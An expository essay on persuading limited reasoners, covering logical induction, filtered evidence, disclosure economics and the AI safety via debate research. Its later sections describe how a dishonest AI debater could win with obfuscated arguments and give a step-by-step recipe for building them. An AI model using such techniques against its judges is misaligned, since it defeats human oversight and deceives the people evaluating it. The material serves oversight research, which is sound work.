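The floor and ceiling barely limit the persuader for most statements. The probabilities of all the sentences add up to 1, so there can be at most 50 questions on which the statement and its negation each have at least a 1% chance of coming up. For almost every other statement, the persuader can move her belief across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. If the process built sentences by picking from 16 symbols at random, for instance, a particular sentence of 20 symbols would have a floor of about 1 in 10²⁴. Her belief in it must still settle eventually, but it may be badly wrong for a very long time before then.

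She also learns little from patterns. If the persuader has announced a thousand statements that all count against x, she still expects the next one to be an ordinary random draw. For the same reason, she can't learn that a source is reliable. If a program has printed a million statements and later proofs have confirmed every one, seeing it print another doesn't make her more confident that the new statement is true.

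Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, attributes this to the imagined sequence having to obey only propositional logic. Appel suggests that the listener should also try out small programs as possible rules and drop any that conflict with the theorems she has seen. The listener could then come to trust a rule such as "whatever that machine prints is true". Appel offers no proof that this works, but soon found that it could leave the listener nearly certain that a rule that had always held would one day stop holding.

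Propositional logic also demands a lot of computation, because checking whether a long list of statements is consistent can mean going through an enormous number of combinations of true and false. Appel points out that a listener who always checks consistency correctly can't be uncertain about hard puzzles of this kind, though real reasoners are.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction does much better with patterns. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the listener's beliefs as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If she gives x a probability of 40% today, anyone can buy or sell shares in x for 40 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more theorems.

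The traders in this market are programs that run in polynomial time. A trader exploits the listener if, across the outcomes not ruled out by the theorems proved so far, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. She is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits her. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard for any order of theorems that a program could generate. Their method lists all the possible traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less and less weight for those further down the list. Each day the listener looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

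So nobody can troll her forever. Suppose a persuader could make her belief in x fall below 40% and rise above 60% infinitely many times. A simple trader could buy a share whenever the price fell below 40 cents and sell it whenever the price rose above 60. It would make at least 20 cents on each swing and never risk more than 40. Its profits would have no limit, so she wouldn't be a logical inductor. Demski's theorem doesn't apply to her because she doesn't get her new prices by applying the odds rule to fixed starting probabilities.

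Her probability approaches 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable statement, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 for every undecidable statement. She also learns patterns before she sees the proofs, which Eisenstat's listener could never do. If a fast program produces an endless series of theorems, she eventually gives each new one a high probability as soon as it appears, even if its proof is far too long for her to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

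But all of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you change a logical inductor's beliefs in any way on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. A listener who believed nothing for the first million days could still meet the standard. So the standard alone doesn't limit how wrong she may be on a given day, or how long a persuader can keep her wrong.

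Their particular method limits the number of swings, but the limit is too high to be useful. The combined trader can never gain more than $1, which also limits the gain of each trader within it, but the limit on each trader's gain doubles with each place down the list. If the trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 is hundredth on the list and has a budget of $1, their proof allows it to earn up to about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, or some 4 × 10³¹ swings of 20 cents. Most traders are much further down. The proof also puts no limit on how long each swing lasts. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the method has "poor convergence bounds" and is impractical.

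This matters whenever the listener has to act by a certain date. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that an AI agent could use logical induction to judge whether another program will cooperate with it before it has a proof either way. If the agent has to decide on day 50, it has no guarantee about its beliefs on that day. A persuader who only needs the agent to be wrong that day still succeeds if the agent works out the truth later.

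## Whether the listener can correct for selection or should stop listening

A listener who can't work out everything the persuader knows can still ask why it chose to say one thing and not another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* considers a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. He can't legally say anything false, but he can withhold facts. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If the buyer treats each true statement as if she had found it by chance, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes.

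### Updating on the choice to say it

Yudkowsky calls such statements filtered evidence: they are true, but someone chose them for their effect. The standard remedy is to update on the fact that the speaker chose to say X, and not just on X:

odds after = odds before × P(speaker says X | H) / P(speaker says X | not H)

In the essay's example, a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. But the right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report:

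| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Pick three tosses in advance and report how they land | 89% |
| Name three heads at random if there are at least three | 59% |
| Name the first three heads | 11% |
| Name every head | 6% |

Under the last rule, the other seven tosses must have been tails. Under the second, the report means little because the speaker could nearly always make one like it. The tosses include at least three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads, and 70% of the time if it favours tails.

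The listener may not know which rule the speaker is following. If she thinks the first two rules are equally likely, she should end up at 64%, well below the midpoint of 74%. A speaker who picked three tosses in advance would seldom have three heads to report, so the report makes it 84% likely that the speaker was selecting.

Yudkowsky also warns against using this remedy to dismiss every unwelcome argument. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably already heard her own side's best points, so she learns nothing new when her opponent omits them, and the blue stamp is still evidence.

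### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have a more optimistic result, known as unravelling. Suppose every house has an inspection score from 1 to 10, and sellers can show the report or withhold it but can't alter it. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average houses, the owner of a 10 would show her report. The best house among the remaining sellers would then be a 9, so its owner would show her report too, and so on down, until buyers could conclude that any seller who stayed silent had a house that scored 1.

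Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a general proof for a salesman who has any number of facts about a product and sells more when the buyer's estimate of its quality is higher.

1. The salesman can always report everything. He will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high.
2. The buyer's estimate is therefore never lower than the full facts would support.
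3. She understands how salesmen choose their reports, so her estimates are right on average.
4. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can't ever be too high. She ends up with the estimate she would have reached if he had told her everything.

Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in 1980. By this argument, the listener who heard a promoter's six good signs about a company could correct for his selection. If she knew that there were twelve signs and that he would mention all the good ones, she would count the six he left out as bad and return to even odds.

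To correct for selection, the listener has to know what the persuader wants, what facts it could have reported and whether it has them. Milgrom's model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has heard. She isn't fooled on average, but she learns less than she would from hearing all the facts.

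Unravelling also fails if some sellers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad news can then hide among those with no news. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $10,000, and half the sellers have had their cars inspected. Sellers who know their car is worth less than about $4,100 will keep quiet, and buyers will pay about $4,100 for any car whose seller is silent. Even if 90% of sellers had an inspection, those with cars worth less than about $2,400 could still keep quiet.

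A persuader with a computational advantage can hide what it has found by claiming that it hasn't done the calculation. In chess, both players can see the board, but a beginner can't see which lines a master has examined. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies listeners who are unsure of both the facts and what the speaker knows. One of its examples is the testimony of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives were still murky ten years later, according to the paper.

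A second persuader may help. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition isn't generally enough for a listener who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for scepticism and prior knowledge. In the country-house theft, the persuader who blamed a guest had to hold back one of three photographs. A rival who wanted to clear the guests would show it. This works only if the rival can find the missing fact and the listener can verify it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rivals competed over interpretations instead, and the listener learned nothing from them.

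### Only the persuader can run the simulation

To correct for selection, the listener has to estimate what the persuader would have said if its claim had been false. Suppose the persuader thinks a thousand times faster than the listener and has a good model of how she reacts to arguments. In the hour she spends judging one argument, it can test a thousand on the model and pick the most convincing. She would need a thousand hours to repeat the search and see which arguments it rejected. If she could predict exactly which arguments the persuader would find, she could find them herself, and the persuader would have no advantage.

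A persuader can use an imperfect model of the listener, which it could build by testing messages on a million similar people. The model can also account for her defences. If she gives every argument half its apparent weight, the persuader can look for arguments that would still convince someone who does this.

A rough correction might still be possible without simulating the persuader. Say that an argument has a 5% chance of looking flawless to her if its conclusion is true and a 1% chance if it is false. The persuader tries several independent arguments on its model of her and presents one that looks flawless. If she starts with even odds, this is what she should believe afterwards:

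| Arguments the persuader tried | Probability that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The listener hears one flawless-looking argument, however many the persuader tried. The right response depends on that number, which she usually can't observe. She could protect herself by assuming it is very large, but then no argument of this kind would persuade her, even if it came from an honest persuader who tried only one.

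### Four properties that no listener can combine

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that there is a deeper obstacle. He considers a listener who hears a series of remarks and updates on them by the odds rule. According to his argument, she can't have all four of these properties:

- **Rich hypotheses:** for any list of statements that a program could generate, she gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
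- **Trust in the speaker's honesty:** given that the speaker claims X, she is certain of X.
- **Minimal consistency:** her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs:** a program can calculate her probabilities.

Demski labels this a theorem or conjecture and argues for it informally. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the speaker works through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in some fixed order. Because her hypotheses are rich, she gives this possibility some probability from the start.
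2. Every remark fits this hypothesis, and rivals that predict a different remark drop out when they turn out to be wrong. After finitely many remarks, she is more than 50% sure that the speaker will list every theorem.
3. She is therefore more than 50% sure that the speaker will eventually claim any given theorem. Since she trusts the speaker, she must be more than 50% sure of the theorem itself.
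4. By minimal consistency, she is less than 50% sure of every refutable statement. A program that computed her beliefs could then sort theorems from refutable statements, the same impossibility that makes trolling work.

Trusting the speaker slightly less wouldn't help the listener. If she is 90% sure that the speaker will list every theorem, and at least 90% sure of anything it claims, she must still be at least 81% sure of each theorem. This problem arises even though the speaker in this proof isn't trying to mislead her.

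One objection is that the listener could be confident that the speaker lists theorems but wrong about which statements are theorems. Demski replied that standard probability theory rules this out, because it assumes that anyone who believes a hypothesis already expects every remark the hypothesis implies.

Another objection is that the result has little to do with honesty or filtering, and only shows that a listener can't perfectly model a speaker as complex as herself. Demski answered that each assumption alone allows her hypotheses to include a perfect model of the speaker. But he conceded that, as research, the result would be better framed as a limit on giving Eisenstat's untrollable listener richer ways to learn. He had arrived at it while thinking about filtered evidence, and still thought it was a problem for the standard treatment.

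Demski's essay gives no practical case in which the standard treatment fails. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* offers one, in which two political camps each have many news sources of unknown reliability. A reader persuaded by either camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable, even though both camps include reliable sources that report selected facts accurately. One reply to this argument calls for a mathematical statement and proof of the claimed impossibility, and points out that readers can often consult the underlying court ruling or scientific paper. The case describes a real difficulty but doesn't show that it is insurmountable.

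A bounded listener cannot satisfy all of Demski's assumptions. Eisenstat's listener lacks rich hypotheses, and a logical inductor does not use the odds rule.

### When free information does harm

If correcting for selection is too hard, the listener could refuse to listen. An ideal reasoner would have no reason to refuse, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers her expected utility, the average value of the outcomes she expects from her best choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

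The proof compares deciding now with deciding after learning the answer to some question. A listener who decides now has to choose one act for all the possible answers, but if she waits, she can choose the best act for each answer. Waiting can't be worse on average, because she could still choose the act she would have chosen now, whatever the answer was.

For example, *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) uses a choice equivalent to a bet that pays $20 if a claim is true and costs $30 if it is false. The bet is worth taking only if the claim is more than 60% likely, so a listener who starts at 50% will decline. Suppose a free test has a one-third chance of showing that the claim is false and otherwise raises its probability to 75%. She can take the bet only in the second case, where it earns $7.50 on average, so the test is worth $5 to her.

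Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that the proof of the theorem assumes the listener will update correctly once she has the answer. It also assumes that learning the answer doesn't change the value of her options, as learning the ending of a crime novel could change the value of reading it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) interprets a version of the theorem as showing that an ideal reasoner trusts a better-informed version of herself. A bounded reasoner may have good reason not to, particularly if a persuader will supply the information.

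Whitmeyer shows how the listener can lose. Suppose a weaker test either shows that the claim is false or should raise its probability to 56%. An ideal reasoner would decline the bet in both cases. A listener who overreacts and raises the probability to 62.5% takes the bet, and she ends up $1.67 worse off on average than she would have been without the test, even though it was free and accurate. With higher stakes, there is no limit to how much she can lose by overreacting.

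Underreaction is much safer. If the listener's new belief always lies between her old belief and the correct one, she can never do worse on average than with no information. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves a related result, that nobody can exploit an agent who underreacts. But the listener does miss some opportunities. Suppose a test is equally likely to put the correct probability at 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, and she moves only halfway there from 50%. She will decline a good bet in the middle case and earn $4.58 on average, compared with $5 if she updated fully and nothing if she ignored the test.

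Partial distrust can produce this kind of caution. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a listener whose alternative theory is that a source is uninformative underreacts to surprises in every experiment.

Whether underreacting to an argument is safe depends on where the correct belief lies, so discounting arguments is not always better than refusing them. If the persuader tried a thousand arguments before choosing one, the listener should hardly change her belief, and going even a tenth of the way to the persuader's conclusion is an overreaction. Sometimes she should move in the opposite direction, as when the chess master's evasive reply to the beginner was bad news about her position. She can be sure that she has discounted an argument enough only if she does not move at all.

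Limited listeners may also stop listening just to save effort. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, consider someone for whom absorbing each piece of evidence takes a little effort. Once she is confident enough, it is rational for her to ignore all further evidence because the next piece isn't worth the effort. This gives a persuader who speaks first an advantage. If she starts at even odds, each sign doubles or halves them, and she stops at 8 to 1, then three good signs at the start end her inquiry, even if ten bad ones would have followed.

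### Refusing arguments one can't fault

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends refusal. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander thought that most people were right not to have it. He had once read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. His argument runs roughly like this:

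1. In a field I know little about, a skilled arguer can make false claims as convincing to me as true ones.
2. The fact that an argument convinces me is therefore no evidence that its conclusion is true.
3. So I should ignore the argument and keep the belief I started with.

The last two steps follow from the odds rule, since evidence that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1. The first premise is open to dispute and is more plausible in some fields than in others. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except when judging carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about. If the persuader has a large computational advantage, the premise could be true even in fields the listener knows well.

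The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defended refusal on different grounds in his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He counts someone as open-minded towards an argument if she is willing to lose confidence in her own view when she has spent time on the argument, finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarizes his case against always being open-minded:

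1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you can't find the flaw in an argument against it.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it is a decisive reason for doing. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you normally shouldn't drink it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.
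4. If you know that a conclusion is false, you can thereby know that the argument for it is misleading.
5. So you should sometimes disregard an argument because you know that its conclusion is false.

The first premise is easiest to accept for Zeno's arguments that nothing ever moves, because people knew that things move long before anyone could say where Zeno went wrong. Fantl extends the premise to disputed matters such as vaccination and whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone.

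The obvious objection is that this is dogmatic. Gilbert Harman and Saul Kripke had already presented similar reasoning as a paradox, because it seems to allow anyone who knows something to ignore all future evidence against it. A common answer is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge, and with it the permission to ignore evidence. Fantl accepts the dogmatic conclusion when the knowledge survives, and argues that it can survive a counterargument that appears flawless.

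People will also apply the rule when they only think they know. Fantl replies that any true conditional can be misapplied. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true, although people sometimes mistake a loaded gun for an empty one. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help the listener much. She can open the chamber to check whether a gun is empty, but she may have no comparable way to check whether she knows something, and Fantl admits that he says little about this in his book.

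Fantl also claims that amateurs should sometimes be less swayed than experts by an argument in which they can't find a flaw. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that an argument is sound. An expert who would find a flaw 90% of the time if there were one, but finds none, should raise that estimate to 34%. An amateur who also finds none, but would find a flaw only 10% of the time, should raise it to 5.5%. She should raise it further if she learns that experts have also failed to find a flaw. Fantl agrees that learning this could destroy her knowledge.

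Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes knowledge easier to keep. As Fantl reports the objection, an amateur's sense that something is obvious is unreliable because she hasn't trained it on a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl answers that amateurs often have other strong support, as most people do for the belief that the earth goes round the sun. The 5% in the example needs such support. If the amateur's starting belief is badly wrong, ignoring arguments will preserve the mistake.

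She could also listen but resolve not to change her mind. McCormick (2024) argues in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that engaging closed-mindedly with misleading arguments can be fruitful. But this is risky if the persuader has tested its arguments on a model of her, because it may have found an argument that will move her despite her resolve.

### The true arguments she loses

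A listener who ignores every argument she can't check will also ignore correct ones. If a persuader has a 400-page proof that the bridge she is standing on will collapse, and she can't tell it from a clever fake, she will stay on the bridge. She may also lose help with her own reasoning, which the usual calculation of information's value can leave out. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits gives her no information about the secret, but it reduces the combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million.

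Whether the listener should stop listening depends on the stakes and on how many persuaders are honest. Take again the bet that pays $20 if the claim is true and costs $30 if it is false, and suppose the claim is true half the time. Honest persuaders recommend the bet only when the claim is true. Dishonest ones always recommend it, with arguments she can't fault. If 80% of persuaders are honest and she follows every recommendation, she makes $7 on average for each persuader she meets. If only 20% are honest, she loses $2. She should listen if more than a third are honest. But if a false claim would cost her $300 instead of $30, she should listen only if more than 93% are honest.

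She may not know these proportions, and a dishonest persuader can give good advice for months to improve its record. If she refuses only the arguments she can't check, a selection of facts she can check, such as the promoter's six good signs, can still mislead her.

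## Arguments with an error that nobody can find

A listener who can't check an argument could ask someone as capable as the persuader to check it for her. Debate applies this idea by having two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. When researchers tried it with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake.

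### Two debaters and a judge

Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which debater said the most useful true things. One debater's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the AI debaters on the verdicts, so if honesty wins debates, the debaters should learn to be honest. This depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested case by case.

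In one example of a debate, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters could say much more about both places, but the judge only has to follow the line of argument that they expect to decide the matter.

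Debate could also settle a calculation that is far too long for the judge to do. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million. The correct number is 78,498, and Bob knows it.

1. Alice has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says 41,538 and 36,962.
2. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 36,960 primes, so he challenges that half.
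3. Alice splits the upper half in two, Bob challenges one of the parts, and so on.
4. After at most 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge has done a few additions and tested one number instead of a million. For numbers of up to 600 digits, the debate would take about 2,000 rounds.

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with only polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE if two debaters play perfectly for a polynomial number of turns. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and is probably much larger. Every PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking who wins a certain game with a limited number of moves and a final position that is quick to score. In the proof, the debaters play this game and the judge scores the final position.

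Perfect play can require unlimited computation. Bob has to know the correct count for every range that Alice names, and for 600-digit numbers the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10^300 steps. They describe the theorem as only an analogy for real debates. Their one experiment gave the debaters private information instead of a computational advantage, so it didn't test the assumption of perfect play. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, while the classifier recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels.

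### People debating physics

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 test of debate at OpenAI with people in every role. The team used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was about whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it doesn't). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The judges knew much less physics than the debaters. The team wanted them to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

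Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. So the team introduced rounds in which each debater supported their answer with a few specific claims and objected to the other debater's claims. The next round was about one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

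Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one step and the ice plus its air bubble when defending another. The team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the point when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't choose the meaning that is now convenient. With human debaters, a teammate who has read the debate only up to that point can stand in for the copy.

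Another problem was that many of the online workers the researchers hired as judges were inattentive. In later debates, the researchers accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

### True claims that mislead together

The new format allowed paltering, in which a dishonest debater makes several true claims that together suggest the wrong answer. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, and whichever she picked would prove true.

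For example, a liar could argue that the chess beginner's position is safe because she is a rook ahead and players who are a rook ahead usually win. Both claims are correct, but the liar has left out the checkmate that the beginner's opponent can force.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the remedy, called meta-debate. In every round, the debaters can also dispute which answer is better given everything both sides have claimed in that round. The honest debater can now accept that the beginner is a rook ahead and argue that this doesn't make her safe. The next round is about the checkmate, which the debaters can play out in front of the judge. This works because the honest debater knows what the liar left out.

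### When the honest debater can't find the mistake

Barnes met a harder problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued roughly as follows:

1. By Bernoulli's principle, water has lower pressure where it flows faster.
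2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. So one pipe squirts farther than the other.

Barnes, the honest debater, was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. The error is probably in step 3. The water at lower pressure is already moving faster, and without friction the two differences cancel out at the opening. This is easy to follow once someone points it out, but Barnes had to look for it without that help.

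The judge could have compared each argument as a whole and preferred the one about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that comparison, because it requires the judge to weigh two large arguments in a subject she doesn't understand. Debate is supposed to give her one small claim to decide.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call such cases obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but neither knows which step is wrong. Irving and others had already seen that honest play might sometimes need too much computation. Barnes and Christiano then found that a liar could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

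### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, is prime. The number is the product of two primes, but nobody has publicly factored it.

The honest debater says that it does, and relies on a test that can show a number is composite (not prime) without finding a factor. One such test uses Fermat's theorem that dividing 2^(N−1) by any prime N greater than 2 leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 can't be prime. The honest debater reports that RSA-2048 fails such a test and gives a proof that only composite numbers can fail it.

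The liar says that RSA-2048 is prime, and makes two claims about some number X:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor from X up to its square root. (A composite number always has one no larger than its square root.)

The liar chooses X so that the smaller factor seems equally likely to be above or below it. Both debaters know that one of the claims is false. If the honest debater could tell which one, it could halve the range that contains the factor, and doing this about a thousand times would reveal the factor. It can't find the factor, so it has to guess which claim to challenge.

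The liar defends the challenged claim by splitting its range in two again. After 20 guesses, the chance that the factor is still in the range under discussion is about one in a million. Eventually the range is small enough for the judge to check, and she almost certainly finds no factor in it, so the liar's last claim is true and the liar wins. Repeated halving exposed the liar in the prime-counting debate because Bob always knew which half was wrong, but here it protects the liar because the challenger has to guess.

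The honest debater can tell the judge that the liar's argument must have a mistake somewhere, but the liar can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the test works. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a debater who vouches for each step, and an opponent who says that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The steps she checks are always right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

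Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then be strong evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean almost nothing. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a famously hard problem.

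### A recipe for other subjects

For subjects where the difficulty is less obvious, Barnes and Christiano give a general method:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong.
3. Make sure the claim is substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help you defend your answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
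5. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer. Defend both of these points in the same way.

They also give a version in pure logic. Say the liar wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false but the second is true, because an implication with a false first part counts as true. So exactly one of the claims is false, and the liar doesn't need to know which.

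To defend A, the liar picks another such statement, B, and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. It defends "A implies F" in the same way with a statement C. There are now four claims, which together prove F. One of them is still false:

| If the truth is | The false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | If B implies A, then A is true |
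| A is true, C is true | C implies "A implies F" |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies "A implies F", then A implies F |

Each round doubles the number of claims without adding another false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, just as each ticket in a lottery will probably lose although one has to win. The honest debater can prove that the whole set is inconsistent with what it knows, but if it picks one claim at random for the judge to examine, it will lose 1,023 times out of 1,024.

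Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. Their examples concerned icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The mistake seemed hard to find without looking at every claim.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the mistakes, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them, but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the experiments more weight, saying that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in them and that training might therefore lead AI debaters to obfuscate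 in some settings.

In the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), Rohin Shah was unsure whether arguments with an error that nobody can find would be a problem in practice, and thought that existing methods for making AI systems robust might deal with them. The theoretical difficulty is better established. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes it as a major obstacle for earlier debate protocols and says that later work solved only some cases.

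### Why honest arguments look the same

Honest experts often argue for a conclusion in a different way from how they reached it, so a judge can't recognize an obfuscated argument by that difference alone. A physicist, for example, may see the answer at once through intuition built up over years. She can't pass that intuition on to a layperson, so she has to construct a different and much longer argument.

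The judge also can't identify a dishonest argument by its length or fragility, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments for comparison. Each already had more than 20 claims, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. In one of them, the debaters' biggest disagreement over a final claim was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater on such claims, the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure, which is probably too much to expect.

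The honest debater could instead start a debate about whether the argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano agreed this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. The honest debater may have only a feeling, based on many solved problems, that one approach will get messy and another won't. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice an argument looked "a bit fishy" because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

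The judge can't solve this with a simple rule. If she accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a mistake, liars can win with obfuscated arguments. If she instead rejects every argument that the opponent says has a hidden mistake, liars can defeat long honest arguments just by claiming that they contain one.

### A champion of equal strength

In most of the cases discussed so far, the listener loses because nobody on her side can match the persuader. In debate, a second debater who can match the persuader argues on her side. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other couldn't refute, but thought that having a system debate a copy of itself would easily prevent this. They also suggested giving each copy access to the other's internal activity, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover "if not to refute".

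An obfuscated argument works even when the honest debater is as capable as the liar and already knows that the conclusion is false. The liar wins because building an argument with a mistake in an unknown place is much easier than finding that mistake.

If both debaters were stronger, they could find mistakes in longer arguments, but the liar could also build longer arguments. The judge is most at risk because she doesn't know which debater is honest.

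### What the judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust a conclusion only if the honest debater has enough computing power to verify the argument for it. If the debaters have only polynomial time, debate can settle only problems in the complexity class MA, instead of all of PSPACE. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes out a proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may choose at random what to check and may have a small chance of being wrong. Most computer scientists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

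For problems in MA, the debaters don't need to take turns. A reader suggested having both write out their arguments in full at the start, so that the honest debater could quote any contradiction or unsupported step. The reply was that this would work for arguments short enough to write down, and was close to how the researchers expected to run debates in practice. With enough computing power to check every step, developers could also train a model to imitate a human checker and have it read both arguments.

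A longer argument can still be trustworthy if it would take many mistakes to make it fail. Suppose an argument has a million steps and the judge can check 1,000 of them at random. If a single bad step can ruin the argument, she has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion holds unless at least 1% of the steps are bad, she would miss a false conclusion less than once in 20,000 times. In the logical version of the recipe, the liar avoids this kind of check by making sure there is never more than one false claim.

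Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this short or this robust. Experts can reasonably be 90% confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson step by step, and the same may be true of AI systems. A system might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system would have to report how well it did on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on. Barnes pointed out to Filan that an efficient system would have thrown those details away.

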